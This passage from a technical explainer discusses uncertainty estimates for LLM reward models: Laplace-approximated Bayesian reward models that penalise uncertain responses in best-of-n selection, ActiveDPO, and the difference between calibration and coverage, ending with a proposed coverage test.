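Gradient-based uncertainty can also help after training, when a developer picks the best of many responses and risks choosing one whose reward is too high by mistake. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, lower the reward of uncertain responses. They first train a reward model with LoRA in the usual way. They then apply the Laplace approximation, which treats the plausible LoRA weights as a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained ones, with covariance H⁻¹. Here H is the curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss plus λI. Expanding the reward to first order around the trained weights gives it a variance of

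Λ = ∇rᵀH⁻¹∇r.

This is the squared width of the confidence ellipsoid for a single response, and unlike the score in *ActiveDPO*, it includes the slope of the sigmoid. But the gradients are taken at the trained weights, so they depend on the same labels that determine H.

The assumption about the reward also differs. A confidence set has to work for every reward in a ball, while a Bayesian interval only has to work on average over rewards drawn from a prior, here a Gaussian distribution over the LoRA weights. The Bayesian interval is therefore narrower, but it can fail badly if the true reward is unlikely under the prior. In the earlier example with 400 comparisons of one pair, it would be about ±0.19, compared with ±0.49 for the confidence set.

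In the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter reward model was used in place of human judgement to label comparisons for a 70-million-parameter reward model. The small model then chose among up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the large model's score for the chosen response eventually fell as the number of candidates grew. Subtracting a multiple of √Λ or Λ from each reward reduced this decline. Averaging several reward models also helped considerably, and combining averaging with the penalty helped further.

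Yang and colleagues found that subtracting Λ worked slightly better than subtracting √Λ. One possible reason is that Λ includes uncertainty about the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, and comparisons cannot reduce that uncertainty. Suppose two responses have variances of 0.01 and 1 before this shared part adds 4 to each. The addition leaves the difference between their penalties at 0.99 if the penalty is Λ, but shrinks it from 0.90 to 0.23 if the penalty is √Λ. Penalizing the uncertainty of the margin over some reference response would avoid the problem.

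### Usefulness, calibration and coverage

Good choices of comparisons are evidence that gradient features help to rank pairs by usefulness, but not that the intervals contain the true reward as often as the theory guarantees. *ActiveDPO* never computes an interval, because its score leaves out ν, ε and the norm radius B. It would choose the same pairs if every width were ten times too small. Yang and colleagues use the size of the uncertainty, but they vary the multiple k of the standard deviation that they subtract, so the choice of k could compensate for a standard deviation that is wrong by a constant factor.

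There is some evidence on calibration. When a model is well calibrated, predictions made with 75 per cent confidence are right 75 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues report that the Laplace method significantly improved the calibration of fine-tuned language models in their earlier work. Mehta and colleagues began evaluating their uncertainty estimates on the trivia questions, whose answers are known, but those estimates come from dropout rather than a kernel.

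A more recent paper, *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, also tests a method without gradient features. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained a reward model to read example comparisons and output a distribution over the probability that people prefer one response to another. They reversed varying shares of the examples and measured how closely the model's preferences on moral dilemmas followed the mix of original and reversed ones. The model's calibration error was lower than that of a language model acting as a judge.

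Calibration does not imply coverage. If every comparison shows its two responses in random order, a model that always gives the first response a 50 per cent chance of being preferred is perfectly calibrated, even though its predictions carry no information about the rewards. If its interval for every margin were ±0.1, most intervals would not contain the true margin.

A developer could test coverage directly in a set-up like that of Yang and colleagues, using the large reward model's scores as the true reward. The developer would draw labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities that those scores imply, fit the small model, and check whether every true margin on a fixed set of held-out pairs lies within its interval. A 95 per cent confidence set should pass in at least 95 per cent of repeated runs, and 100 runs would be enough to distinguish 95 per cent coverage from 80 per cent.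 The developer would also have to report the intervals' widths, since intervals wide enough to include any margin would always pass.
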